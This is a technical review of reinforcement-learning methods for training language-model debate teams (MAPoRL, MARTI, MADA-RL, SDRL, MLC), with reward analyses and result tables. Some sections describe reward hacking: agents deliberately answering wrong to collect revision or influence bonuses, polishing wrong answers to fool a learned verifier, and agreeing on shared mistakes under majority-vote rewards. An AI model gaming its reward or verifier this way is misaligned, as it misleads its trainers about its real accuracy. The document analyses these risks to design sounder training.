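Park and colleagues motivate joint training with a simplified game in which each agent chooses between collaborating and acting independently. Collaboration pays off only if the others collaborate too. To see the consequence, suppose that an agent acting alone earns 0.5, two collaborating agents earn 0.9 each, and an agent that collaborates with an unwilling partner earns 0.3. If the partner collaborates with probability $p$, collaborating is worth

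$$0.9p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.6p,$$

which beats 0.5 only when $p$ exceeds one third.

A frozen partner that collaborates 20% of the time therefore teaches the other agent to work alone. If both agents are learning and both start at 40%, each gains by collaborating more, which makes collaboration more valuable to its partner. If both start at 20%, joint training teaches both to work alone, just as a frozen partner would. A bonus of 0.1 for collaborating lowers the partner's collaboration rate above which collaborating is worthwhile from one third to one sixth, and so does giving each agent the average of the two rewards. The game thus supports training the agents jointly and adding incentives to collaborate.

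### Accuracy by turn

The main experiment used Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.4 billion parameters. Discussions lasted three turns, with two agents in training and three in evaluation. Park and colleagues trained only the second and third turns, so that any improvement would come from the discussion and not from better first answers. The questions came from GSM8K and from ANLI, a set of adversarially written problems in which a model must decide whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. A majority vote determined the group's answer, with partial credit for ties.

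The table gives the group's accuracy in per cent. For models trained and tested on the same kind of question, this is the sum of the published shares of answers that stayed right and answers that became right.

| Test questions | Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| GSM8K | ANLI | 67.7 | 71.2 | 72.0 |
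| ANLI | None | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | ANLI | 48.1 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| ANLI | Mathematics | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 |

Without training, a third turn lowered the group's accuracy on both datasets, even though the untrained models could write up to 600 tokens per answer, twice the trained models' limit on GSM8K. After training on mathematics, the group's accuracy on GSM8K rose by 12 points in the second turn and by about one more in the third.

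Most of the difference on GSM8K came from keeping right answers. In the second turn, the share of answers that went from right to wrong was 9.1% without training and 2.3% with it, while the share that went from wrong to right rose from 10.2% to 14.3%. On ANLI, the trained models corrected more mistakes in the second turn (12.7% against 7.6%) but also changed slightly more right answers to wrong ones (8.6% against 7.2%). Park and colleagues say that training made changes from right to wrong rarer, which is true for GSM8K and for the third turn on ANLI, but not for ANLI's second turn.

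MAPoRL also tested whether the models had become better at answering the questions on their own. On GSM8K without discussion, the original model scored 0.609, the model trained for turn 2 0.604 and the one trained for turn 3 0.611. On ANLI, the scores were 0.451, 0.458 and 0.453. With 1,319 test questions, each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the differences are negligible.

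This is good evidence that the gains depend on having earlier answers in the prompt, but weaker evidence that the agents learned to use one another's reasoning, because the prompt also contains the agent's own previous answer. A model that had only learned to check its own answer would pass the same test. Showing each trained agent its own previous answer alone, then adding its peers' answers, would separate the two skills.

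Agents trained on ANLI reached 0.720 on GSM8K in the third turn, compared with 0.640 for untrained agents. Half of that eight-point gap came from the untrained agents getting worse. The ANLI-trained agents gained 4.3 points from the first turn, about a third of the 13.2 points that training on mathematics produced. Some of what they learned on ANLI carried over to GSM8K, but most of the improvement on GSM8K seems to have needed training on mathematics.

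Park and colleagues also paired Phi-3 with either a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained each pair over two turns. They report that models with different strengths can do better together than either does alone.

### Imitating good debates

Supervised fine-tuning did much worse than reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues generated 12,800 debates with untrained models, discarded badly formatted answers and debates with a wrong final vote, and kept the 1,280 debates whose final answers the verifier scored highest. Models trained to imitate these debates scored 0.578 in the second turn and 0.525 in the third, about 11 points below the untrained models in each turn. Changing the sampling temperature did not remove the drop.

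Selecting debates by their final answers may explain part of the failure. In the untrained GSM8K debates, about 85% of the answers that were right after the second turn had already been right after the first. The filter would therefore keep mostly debates that needed no correction, which teach a model little about revision. ACC-Collab's steered preference pairs avoid this problem. Park and colleagues accept that more data might help and point to two other groups that made repeated fine-tuning work with specially generated examples.

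### Bonuses for revising and persuading

MAPoRL can add four weighted bonuses to the verifier-based reward. Each becomes a penalty of the same size when the change is for the worse.

| Change from one turn to the next | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own answer, when most of the others were right | $+\alpha_1$ | $-\alpha_1$ |
| The agent's own answer, when most of the others were wrong | $+\alpha_0$ | $-\alpha_0$ |
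| The majority's answer, after the agent was right | $+\beta_1$ | $-\beta_1$ |
| The majority's answer, after the agent was wrong | $+\beta_0$ | $-\beta_0$ |

The $\alpha$ bonuses apply to the revised answer, and the $\beta$ bonuses apply to the earlier answer that may have influenced the group. The weight $\alpha_1$ is meant to make agents accept good advice, and $\alpha_0$ is meant to make them find something useful in bad answers. $\beta_1$ rewards agents for persuading others of a right answer, and $\beta_0$ rewards them for wrong answers that still help others.

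The $\beta$ rules have the same weakness as the main reward because they depend only on what happens next. If an agent is right and the majority then moves from right to wrong, the agent loses $\beta_1$, even though its peers went wrong by ignoring it.

Park and colleagues tested these bonuses in two-turn debates, setting one weight at a time to 2. For each setting, they report how often each kind of change occurred and the differences when harmful changes are subtracted from helpful ones. The columns for the two differences appear to be swapped in both sets of results, since the values in each column match the definition of the other. The table gives the differences recomputed from the reported shares, in percentage points.

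| Bonus | Helpful minus harmful changes, without bonus | With bonus | Change reported | Change recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_1$ | 17.57 | 19.24 | +9.5% | +9.5% |
| $\alpha_0$ | 6.81 | 6.78 | +2.57% | −0.4% |
| $\beta_1$ | 1.51 | 1.61 | −1.32% | +6.6% |
| $\beta_0$ | −2.27 | −1.99 | +17.2% | +12.3% |

Park and colleagues conclude that rewarding agents for following a correct majority helped. Their result for $\alpha_1$ holds up, though not quite for the reason they give, because the bonus seems to have helped agents keep right answers rather than fix wrong ones. When the others were right, agents moved from a wrong answer to a right one slightly less often with the bonus (21.9% against 22.9%). The improvement came from agents that already agreed with a correct majority, which switched to a wrong answer 2.7% of the time with the bonus, down from 5.3%. If the figures come from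 the GSM8K test set, that drop is more than three standard errors, even counting each question only once.

The reported gain from $\alpha_0$ is due to a subtraction error. Without the bonus, the two shares are 0.1244 and 0.0563, which differ by 0.0681, but the paper gives 0.0661. With the correct figure, the bonus produces a negligible decline instead of a small improvement.

For $\beta_1$, the swapped columns reverse the conclusion. Park and colleagues report that rewarding persuasion by right agents did not help, but the percentage they give is for cases in which the agent was wrong. The relevant difference rose from 1.51 to 1.61 points, which is too small to mean much. The 1.61 figure also depends on correcting another likely misprint. The paper gives 0.0686 as the share of cases in which the majority went wrong after the agent had been right, which would make the difference −4.56 points.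 A share of 0.0069 gives the printed difference of 1.61.

The measured effect of $\beta_0$ is in the direction Park and colleagues claim, but the results contradict their explanation that the bonus encouraged wrong answers that led to better ones later. With the bonus, the majority corrected itself after an agent's wrong answer less often, in 1.6% of cases instead of 2.3%. The difference improved only because the majority also went from right to wrong less often, in 3.6% of cases instead of 4.5%. The net change of 0.28 points is less than half a standard error on a test set of this size.

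The two sets of results are also hard to reconcile. Without any bonus, the first implies that revision raised the agents' accuracy by 24 points, while the second implies that the majority became slightly less accurate. The results may come from different set-ups or count cases differently. A larger gain from revision need not mean better final answers, because a group that starts with more mistakes has more to correct. When Park and colleagues raised all four weights together in the three-turn experiments, accuracy improved only modestly.

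### When a bonus pays for the wrong thing

Within a single turn, the $\alpha$ bonuses are hard to exploit. When an agent revises its answer, its previous answer and the others' answers are already fixed. The agent loses $\alpha$ if it changes from right to wrong, gains $\alpha$ if it changes from wrong to right, and otherwise gets no bonus or penalty. A right answer therefore always earns exactly $\alpha$ more than a wrong one, where $\alpha$ is $\alpha_1$ or $\alpha_0$ depending on what the others said. The bonuses mostly widen the reward gap between right and wrong revisions, which may be why their effects were modest.

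If an earlier answer also receives credit for a later bonus, training on the total would teach the agent to make a mistake on purpose. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and $\alpha$ is 2. An agent that is right in both turns of a two-turn debate scores $1 + 1 = 2$, while an agent that starts wrong and then corrects itself scores $0 + 1 + 2 = 3$.

MAPoRL's design partly protects against this. It attaches the bonus to the revised answer and treats each turn's weights as separate. The main experiment also left the first turn untrained. A system with one set of weights and one total reward for the whole debate would lack this protection.

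Potential-based shaping removes the incentive altogether. The trainer chooses a function $\Phi$ that rates the current state of the debate, and uses the change in $\Phi$ at each step as the bonus. Without discounting, the bonuses over the whole debate add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where $s_0$ is the state before the first answer and $s_T$ the state after the last. If $\Phi$ is zero at both ends, the total bonus is zero whatever the agents do. The best joint policy therefore stays the best. The same holds for an agent's best response to its peers, so every equilibrium survives too. The shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents reach, since it affects the individual updates along the way. With a discount, the bonus becomes $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$.

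With $\alpha_0 = \alpha_1 = \alpha$, MAPoRL's revision bonus almost fits this form, with a potential $\Phi$ of $\alpha$ when the agent's current answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. But the first bonus comes only after the first answer, so the bonuses sum to $\alpha$ times the change in correctness from the first answer to the last, and the agent can gain reward by starting wrong. Adding a reward of $\alpha$ for a right first answer would fix this. The agent would then receive 4 for two right answers and 3 for a wrong answer followed by a right one. The trainer would also have to deduct $\alpha$ for a right final answer to bring $\Phi$ back to zero, but omitting this deduction only increases the reward for ending right.

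Unequal $\beta$ weights create a worse problem, because they make the size of the bonus depend on whether the agent was right. Suppose $\beta_0 = 2$ and $\beta_1 = 0$, a setting Park and colleagues tested, and an agent's peers tend to start wrong on some type of question. Their chance of recovering is 80% if the agent gives the right answer and 60% if it gives a wrong one. If we take that chance as the next turn's average score, the right answer earns $(1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9$ with no bonus. The wrong answer earns $(0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3$ plus an expected bonus of $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, for a total of 1.5, so the agent gets more reward for being wrong.

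If both weights are 2, the right answer earns 2.5 and the wrong one earns 1.5, so the incentive to answer wrongly disappears. This holds only if the majority excludes the agent's own answer. Otherwise an agent could make the majority wrong and collect a bonus when it recovers. The published shares don't suggest that agents learned either trick, since useful wrong answers became rarer with $\beta_0$ at 2.

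### A later test in MARTI

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *MARTI*, a different group from the one that studied lazy agents, built an open-source system for training teams of language models and included a bonus that they describe as taken from MAPoRL. In their debates, a program compares each agent's answer with the correct one and gives it an immediate reward $R_t$. The trainer then adds a term based on $Q_t$, the agent's own average reward in earlier turns. In "margin mode", the result is

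$$\tilde R_t = R_t + \alpha\,(R_t - Q_t).$$

MARTI has no term that measures an agent's effect on its peers, so it can't test the influence-aware reward, but it does test something close to the revision bonus. If $Q_t$ covers only the previous turn, margin mode is identical to MAPoRL's rule with $\alpha_0 = \alpha_1$, because under both an agent gains $\alpha$ when it corrects itself and loses $\alpha$ when it abandons a right answer.

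A second option, "quality mode", is supposed to encourage consistency. It replaces the difference with $Q_t R_t - (1 - Q_t)(1 - R_t)$, which simplifies to $R_t + Q_t - 1$, so the two modes differ only in a constant and in the sign of $Q_t$. Since $Q_t$ is fixed before the agent writes its new answer, both modes make a right answer worth $1 + \alpha$ more than a wrong one. The choice between them affects only how noisy the updates are.

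The comparison with and without shaping used Qwen2.5-3B on three sets of competition problems, with two agents debating for two rounds. Scores are percentages.

| Training | AIME24 | AMC | MATH-500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 36.1 | 66.7 | 37.6 |
| Debate, without shaping | 6.6 | 36.6 | 66.7 | 36.6 |
| Debate, with shaping | 16.7 | 49.4 | 70.8 | 45.6 |

Without shaping, training a debate did no better than training one agent, but with shaping the average rose by nine points. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 38.1 to 43.1, when three agents answered separately and another combined their answers. They attribute the difference to smoother learning signals and argue that rewards based only on the outcome are more likely to cause instability and reward hacking.

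Weighting the three tests equally makes the gain look larger than it is. Ten points on AIME24 are only three problems, while the four points on MATH-500 are about 20 problems. The comparison also doesn't report how much results vary across training runs, and one unstable run without shaping could account for much of the gap.

If the effect is real, margin mode probably works as a baseline. These runs used REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient method that compares each reward with the average over the whole batch. Without shaping, easy questions therefore tend to produce positive advantages and hard ones negative advantages. Subtracting the agent's earlier score removes some of that difference. Shaping would then help by making credit less noisy, even though it doesn't measure influence. The value critic in MAPoRL already removes much of this noise, which would explain why a similar bonus added less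 there.

With a second model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained debate also scored slightly higher on average (32.1%) than a vote among four answers from one trained agent (30.0%).

### When the verifier can be fooled

Because MAPoRL takes its main reward from a learned verifier, agents can raise their reward by making wrong answers look right. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. A group that is right 80% of the time has an average score of

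$$0.95 \times 0.8 + 0.15 \times 0.2 = 0.79 .$$

If the group learns a style that gets 60% of its wrong answers accepted, its average score rises to 0.86 even if its accuracy falls to 75%. Verifier errors that are unrelated to anything the agents can control only weaken the training signal, but training reinforces behavior that gets wrong answers accepted.

Discussion can spread such a style within a single debate. Suppose a polished but wrong first answer scores 0.9 and the other agents copy it. Under the influence-aware reward, the agent that wrote it receives 0.9 for the first turn. If the others instead copy a correct but clumsy answer that scores 0.7, its author receives only 0.7. A majority vote can't correct a mistake that all the agents have adopted.

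The bonuses could magnify small errors in the verifier's scores. If the trainer counts an answer as right when the verifier scores it above 0.5, rewording a wrong answer so that its score rises from 0.49 to 0.51 adds 0.02 to the score and, with $\alpha = 2$, also earns a bonus of 2. Using the known correct answer to award the bonuses would prevent this.

As a precaution, Park and colleagues trained the verifier and the agents on different questions. For mathematics, they trained the verifier on 7,463 GSM8K examples and the agents on 12,800 synthetic problems. For ANLI, they used 10,000 and 12,800 examples respectively. They then measured accuracy against the correct answers, and the rise to 80.9% on GSM8K shows that the agents did more than exploit the verifier's errors. One could check whether they also learned to exploit those errors by measuring whether the gap between the verifier's scores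 and true accuracy widened during training.

A reward that doesn't use known answers carries a similar risk. Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on the AIME questions themselves with test-time reinforcement learning, which treats the most common answer as correct. Agents can therefore earn the reward by agreeing on the same mistake. The trained debaters still reached 66.7% on AIME, which suggests that the most common answer was right often enough to be useful.

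When the correct answers are available, it is safer to have a program score the final answer and to use the verifier only as the potential $\Phi$. If each message's return includes all the later shaping terms, they cancel no matter how inaccurate the verifier is. A misleading verifier could then slow training or lead it to a poor local optimum, but it could not make a wrong final answer earn more reward than a right one.

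## Training first answers and corrections separately: MADA-RL and self-debate

MAPoRL rewards an answer both for being right and for the answers that follow it, which makes credit hard to assign. A simpler approach is to ignore an answer's influence on later ones. The trainer rewards first answers only for their own correctness, then puts them into a second prompt as fixed text and rewards the revised answers for their own correctness. Answering and revising then become ordinary single-agent problems, each with a much less noisy reward than a team vote. Of the two 2026 methods that work this way, MADA-RL trains separate agents in stages, while Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL) trains one model on both tasks at once.

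### The stages of MADA-RL

In *MADA-RL*, Martino Pulici and colleagues build six agents from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. Three generators write first answers, and three critics read them and write new answers, whereas ACC-Collab's critic only comments on the actor's answer. All six agents share the same frozen weights, and each has its own LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights about 1% of the model's size.

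1. **Train the generators.** Each generator trains alone with GRPO on its own set of 7,500 maths problems, with four sampled answers per problem.
2. **Freeze them and store their answers.** Every generator answers every problem once. The trainer adds the three answers to the problem's prompt and records $g$, the fraction that are right.
3. **Train the critics.** Each critic starts from the original model and trains alone on a third of these new prompts.

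When the team answers a new question, its score is the mean accuracy of the three critics. No agent reads a critic's answer in a two-round debate, so a critic affects the score only through its own answer. Rewarding the critic for that answer's accuracy therefore credits it for exactly what it contributes to the score. The generators' credit is less accurate because their answers affect the score only by influencing the critics' answers.

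Both roles receive 2 points for a right answer, plus a length term that ranges from +0.5 for the shortest of the four sampled answers to −0.5 for the longest. The length term is never positive for a wrong answer.

### Does the critic's reward favour corrections?

For a critic with reward $R_C$, the advantage is

$$A_C = R_C - 2g .$$

If one of the three generators is right, $g = 1/3$. Ignoring length, a critic gets $2 - 2/3 = +1.33$ for a right answer and $0 - 2/3 = -0.67$ for a wrong one.

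Pulici and colleagues call this a counterfactual advantage and say it trains critics to improve on the generators "rather than to merely reproduce a correct answer", but the full set of values doesn't support that claim.

| Generators right | Right critic | Wrong critic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | +2.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| 1 of 3 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | +0.67 | −1.33 | 2 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.00 | −2.00 | 2 |

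A right answer always earns the critic 2 points more than a wrong one, whether every generator missed the question or they all got it right. The value of $g$ is fixed before the critic writes anything, so $2g$ is a baseline that doesn't change the expected policy gradient. Maximising the critic's improvement over a fixed score is therefore the same as maximising its accuracy.

To favour corrections, the trainer would have to make the difference depend on $g$. For example, multiplying the 2 points for a right answer by $2 - g$ would make it worth 4 points when all the generators were wrong and 2 when they were all right. Setting $\alpha_0$ above $\alpha_1$ in MAPoRL can have a similar effect.

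### What the subtraction can change

A baseline can still make training less noisy. If the size of the gradient doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, the noise grows with the mean squared advantage. For a critic that is right with probability $p$, this is

$$4\left[p(1-p) + (p-g)^2\right],$$

which is smallest when $g = p$. The table compares baselines for a question that one of three generators got right.

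| Baseline | Critic right 40% of the time | Critic right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60 | 3.60 |
| Generators' score | 0.98 | 1.64 |
| Average of the other three samples | 1.28 | 0.48 |
| Critic's true expected reward | 0.96 | 0.36 |

The generators' score works well as a baseline while the critic is about as accurate as the generators, but less well once the critic has learned to pick out the right answer, because the stored score doesn't change as the critic improves. A baseline computed from the critic's own samples, as in GRPO, rises with the critic's accuracy.

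The subtraction can also supply a signal about accuracy when all four sampled critic answers are right or all four are wrong, where GRPO has none. For example, four wrong critic answers each get an advantage of −0.67 if one generator was right. But the advantage is still zero, and gives no signal about accuracy, on the hardest questions, where generators and critics are all wrong, and on the easiest, where they are all right.

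These extra updates could matter with groups as small as four. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the group average with a fixed reference in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, so that every right answer got +1 and every wrong one −1. With four samples per question, accuracy on grade-school maths problems reached 73.8%, compared with 28.4% when they subtracted the group average from each reward and divided by the standard deviation. With eight samples, the scores were 85.8% and 81.7%. The 9-billion-parameter model scored only 25.5% before training, which is surprisingly low for its size, so much of the gain may have come from learning the expected answer format.

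MADA-RL's formula also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that this division, unlike the choice of baseline, changes the objective by giving extra weight to questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. With four samples, the effect on accuracy is slight because the standard deviation of the right-or-wrong scores is either 0.43 or 0.50 in every group that contains both right and wrong answers.

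The division has a larger effect on length. Suppose all four answers are right and have 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. GRPO gives them advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so it discourages the longest answer about as strongly as it would normally discourage a wrong one. With $g = 1/3$, MADA-RL's formula gives +1.83, +1.50, +1.17 and +0.83, which still favours short answers but reinforces all four. If MADA-RL's advantage improves accuracy, this may be part of the reason.

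Clipping can make the baseline matter too. Suppose the critic makes a single choice between a right and a wrong answer, with a 10% chance of being right. If all the generators were wrong, right answers have an advantage of +2 and wrong ones zero. With MADA-RL's clipping range of 0.2, the incentive ends once the chance of a right answer has risen by a fifth, to 12%. If one generator was right, wrong answers have a negative advantage, and the incentive lasts until their probability has fallen by a fifth, from 90% to 72%. This can raise the chance of a right answer to 28%. Clipping could therefore slow learning on the questions that most need correction. But it has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the probability ratio is then still 1.

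Two baselines that produce equally noisy gradients can lead to different results. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) reports that, in experiments with such pairs, a low baseline tended to make the policy repeat whatever it had already tried, while a high one made it more likely to try something else. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that this effect may matter more than the reduction in noise. In MADA-RL, the baseline is lowest when every generator was wrong, so a critic that happens to answer correctly in that case gets a strong push to repeat its answer, while its wrong answers get no push.

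### What MADA-RL gained

Pulici and colleagues tested the agents on five sets of maths problems. For comparison, they filled all six roles with copies of other models built from the same base model. Other groups had trained two of these models, STILL-3 and DeepScaleR, on much more data, updating all the weights. The LoRA versions are copies retrained by updating only an adapter.

| Model in the debate | Accuracy (%) | Critics' correction rate (%) | Tokens per question |
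|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.9 | 18.5 | 30,221 |
| MADA-RL | 41.9 | 19.6 | 33,818 |
| Open-RS2 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 30,572 |
| STILL-3, LoRA | 41.3 | 18.8 | 33,865 |
| DeepScaleR, LoRA | 40.5 | 18.3 | 30,763 |
| STILL-3 | 43.1 | 17.5 | 26,629 |
| DeepScaleR | 44.3 | 16.9 | 25,522 |

MADA-RL's gain of 2.0 points over the base model has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 3.0. The interval accounts for randomness in sampling answers from the trained agents but not for differences between training runs. DeepScaleR scored 2.4 points higher than MADA-RL while generating about a quarter fewer tokens. MADA-RL's advantage is that it takes fewer resources to train, since its six adapters together have 110 million trainable parameters, one sixteenth as many as the full model.

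The critics account for most of MADA-RL's improvement. Working alone, the base model scored 36.1% and the trained generators averaged 36.7%. Debate added 3.8 points for the base model and 5.2 for MADA-RL. But debate also added 5.0 points for DeepScaleR, which wasn't trained as a critic, so a large gain from debate doesn't require MADA-RL's method.

The correction rate is the percentage of questions on which the critics' answer fixes the generators' consensus. Pulici and colleagues treat MADA-RL's 19.6% as evidence that the counterfactual advantage taught critics to correct errors. That is only 0.3 points above Open-RS2's rate, and Open-RS2 was slightly less accurate overall than the base model. The correction rate also doesn't count the cases where critics replace a right answer with a wrong one. Teams with better generators have fewer errors to fix, which partly explains DeepScaleR's low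 rate.

Retraining the critics with the standard GRPO advantage tests the new advantage directly. It lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.2. The test can't isolate the effect of the baseline, because it also restores the division by the standard deviation. The paper doesn't report the retrained critics' correction rate, which would show whether the new advantage changed how often critics fix errors.

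Each question takes six model calls, and Pulici and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared MADA-RL with untrained debate or voting using the same amount of inference compute. In the table, MADA-RL used 12% more tokens than the base model in the same debate.

### One model that learns both tasks: SDRL

In *Learning from Self-Debate*, Chenxi Liu and colleagues, a different group from the one that developed MAGRPO, train a single model to solve problems alone and to revise its answers. They use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong and draws others to replace them.

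1. The model writes eight answers to a question. Each earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the trainer compares it with the other seven.
2. The trainer picks two of the eight and puts them into a new prompt, one as the model's own earlier answer and the other as another agent's. The prompt asks the model to find where they conflict, check the reasoning, and either switch or defend its answer.
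3. The model writes four or eight revised answers to this prompt, which earn +1 or −1 and are compared only with one another.
4. The trainer updates the model on both sets of answers.

Suppose three of the eight first answers are right. Each right one gets an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The trainer then pairs a right answer with a wrong one, and six of eight revisions are right. Each right revision gets +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. The right answer in the pair keeps its +1.29 no matter how many of the revisions are right.

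All the answers in each comparison respond to the same prompt, so SDRL avoids the problem GRPO usually has when debates diverge after the first round.

The simplest method is to choose the pair at random. Frequency pairing instead takes one answer from each of the two most common results, so the model always sees a disagreement, though both answers may be wrong. For example, if four of the eight answers are 12, three are 15 and one is the correct 18, the model reads arguments for 12 and 15 and has to find 18 itself.

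### What SDRL gained

Chenxi Liu and colleagues compared SDRL with DAPO training on single answers only. Five copies of a model each answered a question, read one another's answers and revised their own once. A majority vote decided the group's answer both before and after the revision. The table shows averages across four sets of competition problems.

| Model | Training | Vote before debate (%) | Vote after debate (%) | Change |
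|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | DAPO | 32.8 | 33.6 | +0.8 |
| | SDRL, random pairs | 33.6 | 35.8 | +2.2 |
| | SDRL, frequency pairs | 34.1 | 35.8 | +1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | DAPO | 52.8 | 52.9 | +0.1 |
| | SDRL, random pairs | 53.7 | 55.6 | +1.9 |
| | SDRL, frequency pairs | 54.2 | 57.7 | +3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 54.2 | 53.6 | −0.6 |
| | SDRL, random pairs | 56.4 | 60.0 | +3.6 |
| | SDRL, frequency pairs | 56.7 | 61.6 | +4.9 |

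For the 8B model, frequency pairing raised accuracy after debate by 8.0 points. Better first answers account for 2.5 of those points. The other 5.5 came from the debate itself, which now raised accuracy instead of slightly lowering it. The averages weight the small AIME exams as heavily as MATH500, so the exact gains are uncertain.

SDRL generates more training answers per step than DAPO, which could explain part of its lead. To check this, Chenxi Liu and colleagues stopped training the 4B SDRL model after 125 steps instead of 200. Not counting discarded questions, it had by then generated about 384,000 answers, compared with 410,000 for the full DAPO run. The accuracy of its vote was a point lower than DAPO's before debate, at 51.8%, but nearly three points higher after debate, at 55.8%. This is good evidence that practice at revising helped, beyond the effect of the extra computation.

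Individual answers also changed as expected. For the 4B model, 9.4% of answers went from wrong to right under SDRL, compared with 5.3% under DAPO, and 2.2% went from right to wrong, compared with 3.3% under DAPO.

Debate still lowered the 4B model's majority-vote accuracy on MATH500, from 87.0% to 85.9%, although the DAPO-trained model's fell further, from 86.9% to 83.1%. In a case study, wrong first answers averaged 7,121 tokens and right ones 2,227. Chenxi Liu and colleagues suggest that long, wrong solutions dominate the prompt and lead the other agents to make the same mistake.

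The evidence that frequency pairing improves debating is weaker outside mathematics. On four other sets of questions, including common sense and medicine, it raised accuracy after debate from 70.7% to 73.8%, but more than half of that gain was present before the agents read one another's answers.

### What separate training gives up

Neither method rewards a first answer for helping another agent, and this can lower the team's final accuracy. Suppose brief first answers are right 60% of the time and lead to a correct revision 65% of the time, while answers with full working are right 55% of the time but lead to a correct revision 75% of the time. Separate training favours the brief answers, which makes final accuracy ten points lower than it would be with full working. MADA-RL's length reward pushes its generators further towards brief answers.

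Separate training also doesn't account for how one agent's errors relate to another's. Suppose three generators are each right 60% of the time. If they always agree, the critics receive a right answer for 60% of questions. If their errors are independent, the critics receive at least one right answer for 94%. The generators earn the same reward in both cases. Pulici and colleagues try to create variety by training the generators and critics on different problems. Using three copies of one generator and one critic instead lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

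Critics trained against frozen generators also depend on those generators staying the same. MADA-RL's two-round debates meet this condition because the team uses the same frozen generators after training. But if someone later improves or replaces the generators, the critics will have trained on answers from agents no longer in use. The generators also never adapt to the critics, whereas in MAPoRL all the agents can adapt to one another. Still, the critics can tolerate some change in what they read. In a third round they read other critics' answers, which they had never done in training, and accuracy still rose from 41.9% to 43.3%.

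SDRL generates each pair with the model's latest weights, which keeps the examples current but means the model practises only on its own mistakes. Tests with mixed groups suggest that the skill carries over to debates with other models. A group of three 4B agents and two 3B agents gained 5.0 points from debate when all five had trained with SDRL and frequency pairing, compared with 2.5 points when all had trained with DAPO.

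Fresh examples can also become too easy. As training went on, the model learned to settle most disagreements on the training questions, so a growing share of the revision groups had zero advantage. Chenxi Liu and colleagues replaced first-answer groups that gave no signal but did not replace such revision groups, so the model got most of its debating practice early in training.

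## Learning roles and who listens to whom

The methods described so far use the shared score to train what the models write. The same score can also train decisions about how the debate runs, such as what role each model plays, whose answers it reads and when the debate ends.

### Training agents to differ

*Advancing Collaborative Debates with Role Differentiation through Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduces Multi-LLM Cooperation (MLC), a method that trains a team of models to take different roles. Each model gets a short role prompt, such as "Please stick to your point of view for the debate", and a small recurrent network learns to interpret that role as the debate goes on. Each model observes what they all wrote in earlier rounds, and its action is its next reply. Training adjusts the language models, the role networks and two other components described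 below.

The reward is the cosine similarity between a reply and the correct answer, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the vectors representing the two texts align. Li and colleagues report a different measure, accuracy, in their final results. Two solutions that differ only in the last digit probably have very similar vectors, so the reward may be only slightly higher for a right answer than for a wrong one.

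A mixing network divides the credit. Each agent $i$ has an estimate $Q_i$ of future reward, and the network combines these into a team estimate $Q_{tot}$, under the constraint

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 .$$

Training corrects $Q_{tot}$ and passes the correction to each agent in proportion to its slope. If the slopes are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, agent 1's estimate is corrected seven times as strongly as agent 3's. The constraint ensures that a choice that looks better to one agent never looks worse for the team, so each agent can choose alone. But it also prevents the network from representing a problem where agent 1 should use algebra if agent 2 enumerates, and enumerate if agent 2 uses algebra. The network can only learn one of the two arrangements, which effectively gives each agent a fixed role.

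The last component, a role-differentiation module, summarises each agent's observations as a probability distribution and rewards the team when these distributions differ. The printed formula adds the difference between the distributions to a loss that training minimises. This would make the agents more alike, so the sign is probably a mistake.

Different roles have a good theoretical justification. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes a game that a team wins only if the first half of its members all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. Four agents with separate policies can win every time, but four that share one policy win at most one time in eight. Role prompts let copies of one model avoid this limit.

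Li and colleagues tested seven base models on seven sets of maths problems, using 100 questions from each set, two rounds of debate and a majority vote. MLC beat untrained debate in 46 of the 49 combinations of model and problem set. Each model gained between 3.8 and 6.3 points on average. The 18.33-point gain they report for Mistral is for GSM8K alone. The table averages their results for the six Llama models.

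| System | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One untrained model | 56.7 |
| Untrained debate | 59.6 |
| MLC | 64.7 |
| MLC without role prompts | 60.9 |
| MLC without the mixing network | 60.9 |
| MLC without role differentiation | 59.6 |

Taken at face value, the results mean that role differentiation accounts for the whole gain, since training without it works no better than no training. That would be surprising, because fine-tuning towards correct answers usually helps by itself. Leaving out either of the other parts also removes most of the gain, so the parts may depend on one another, or the reduced versions may simply have trained badly. A comparison with a single model fine-tuned on the same reward would help to explain these results, but Li and colleagues don't include one. They also don't measure what roles the models learned.

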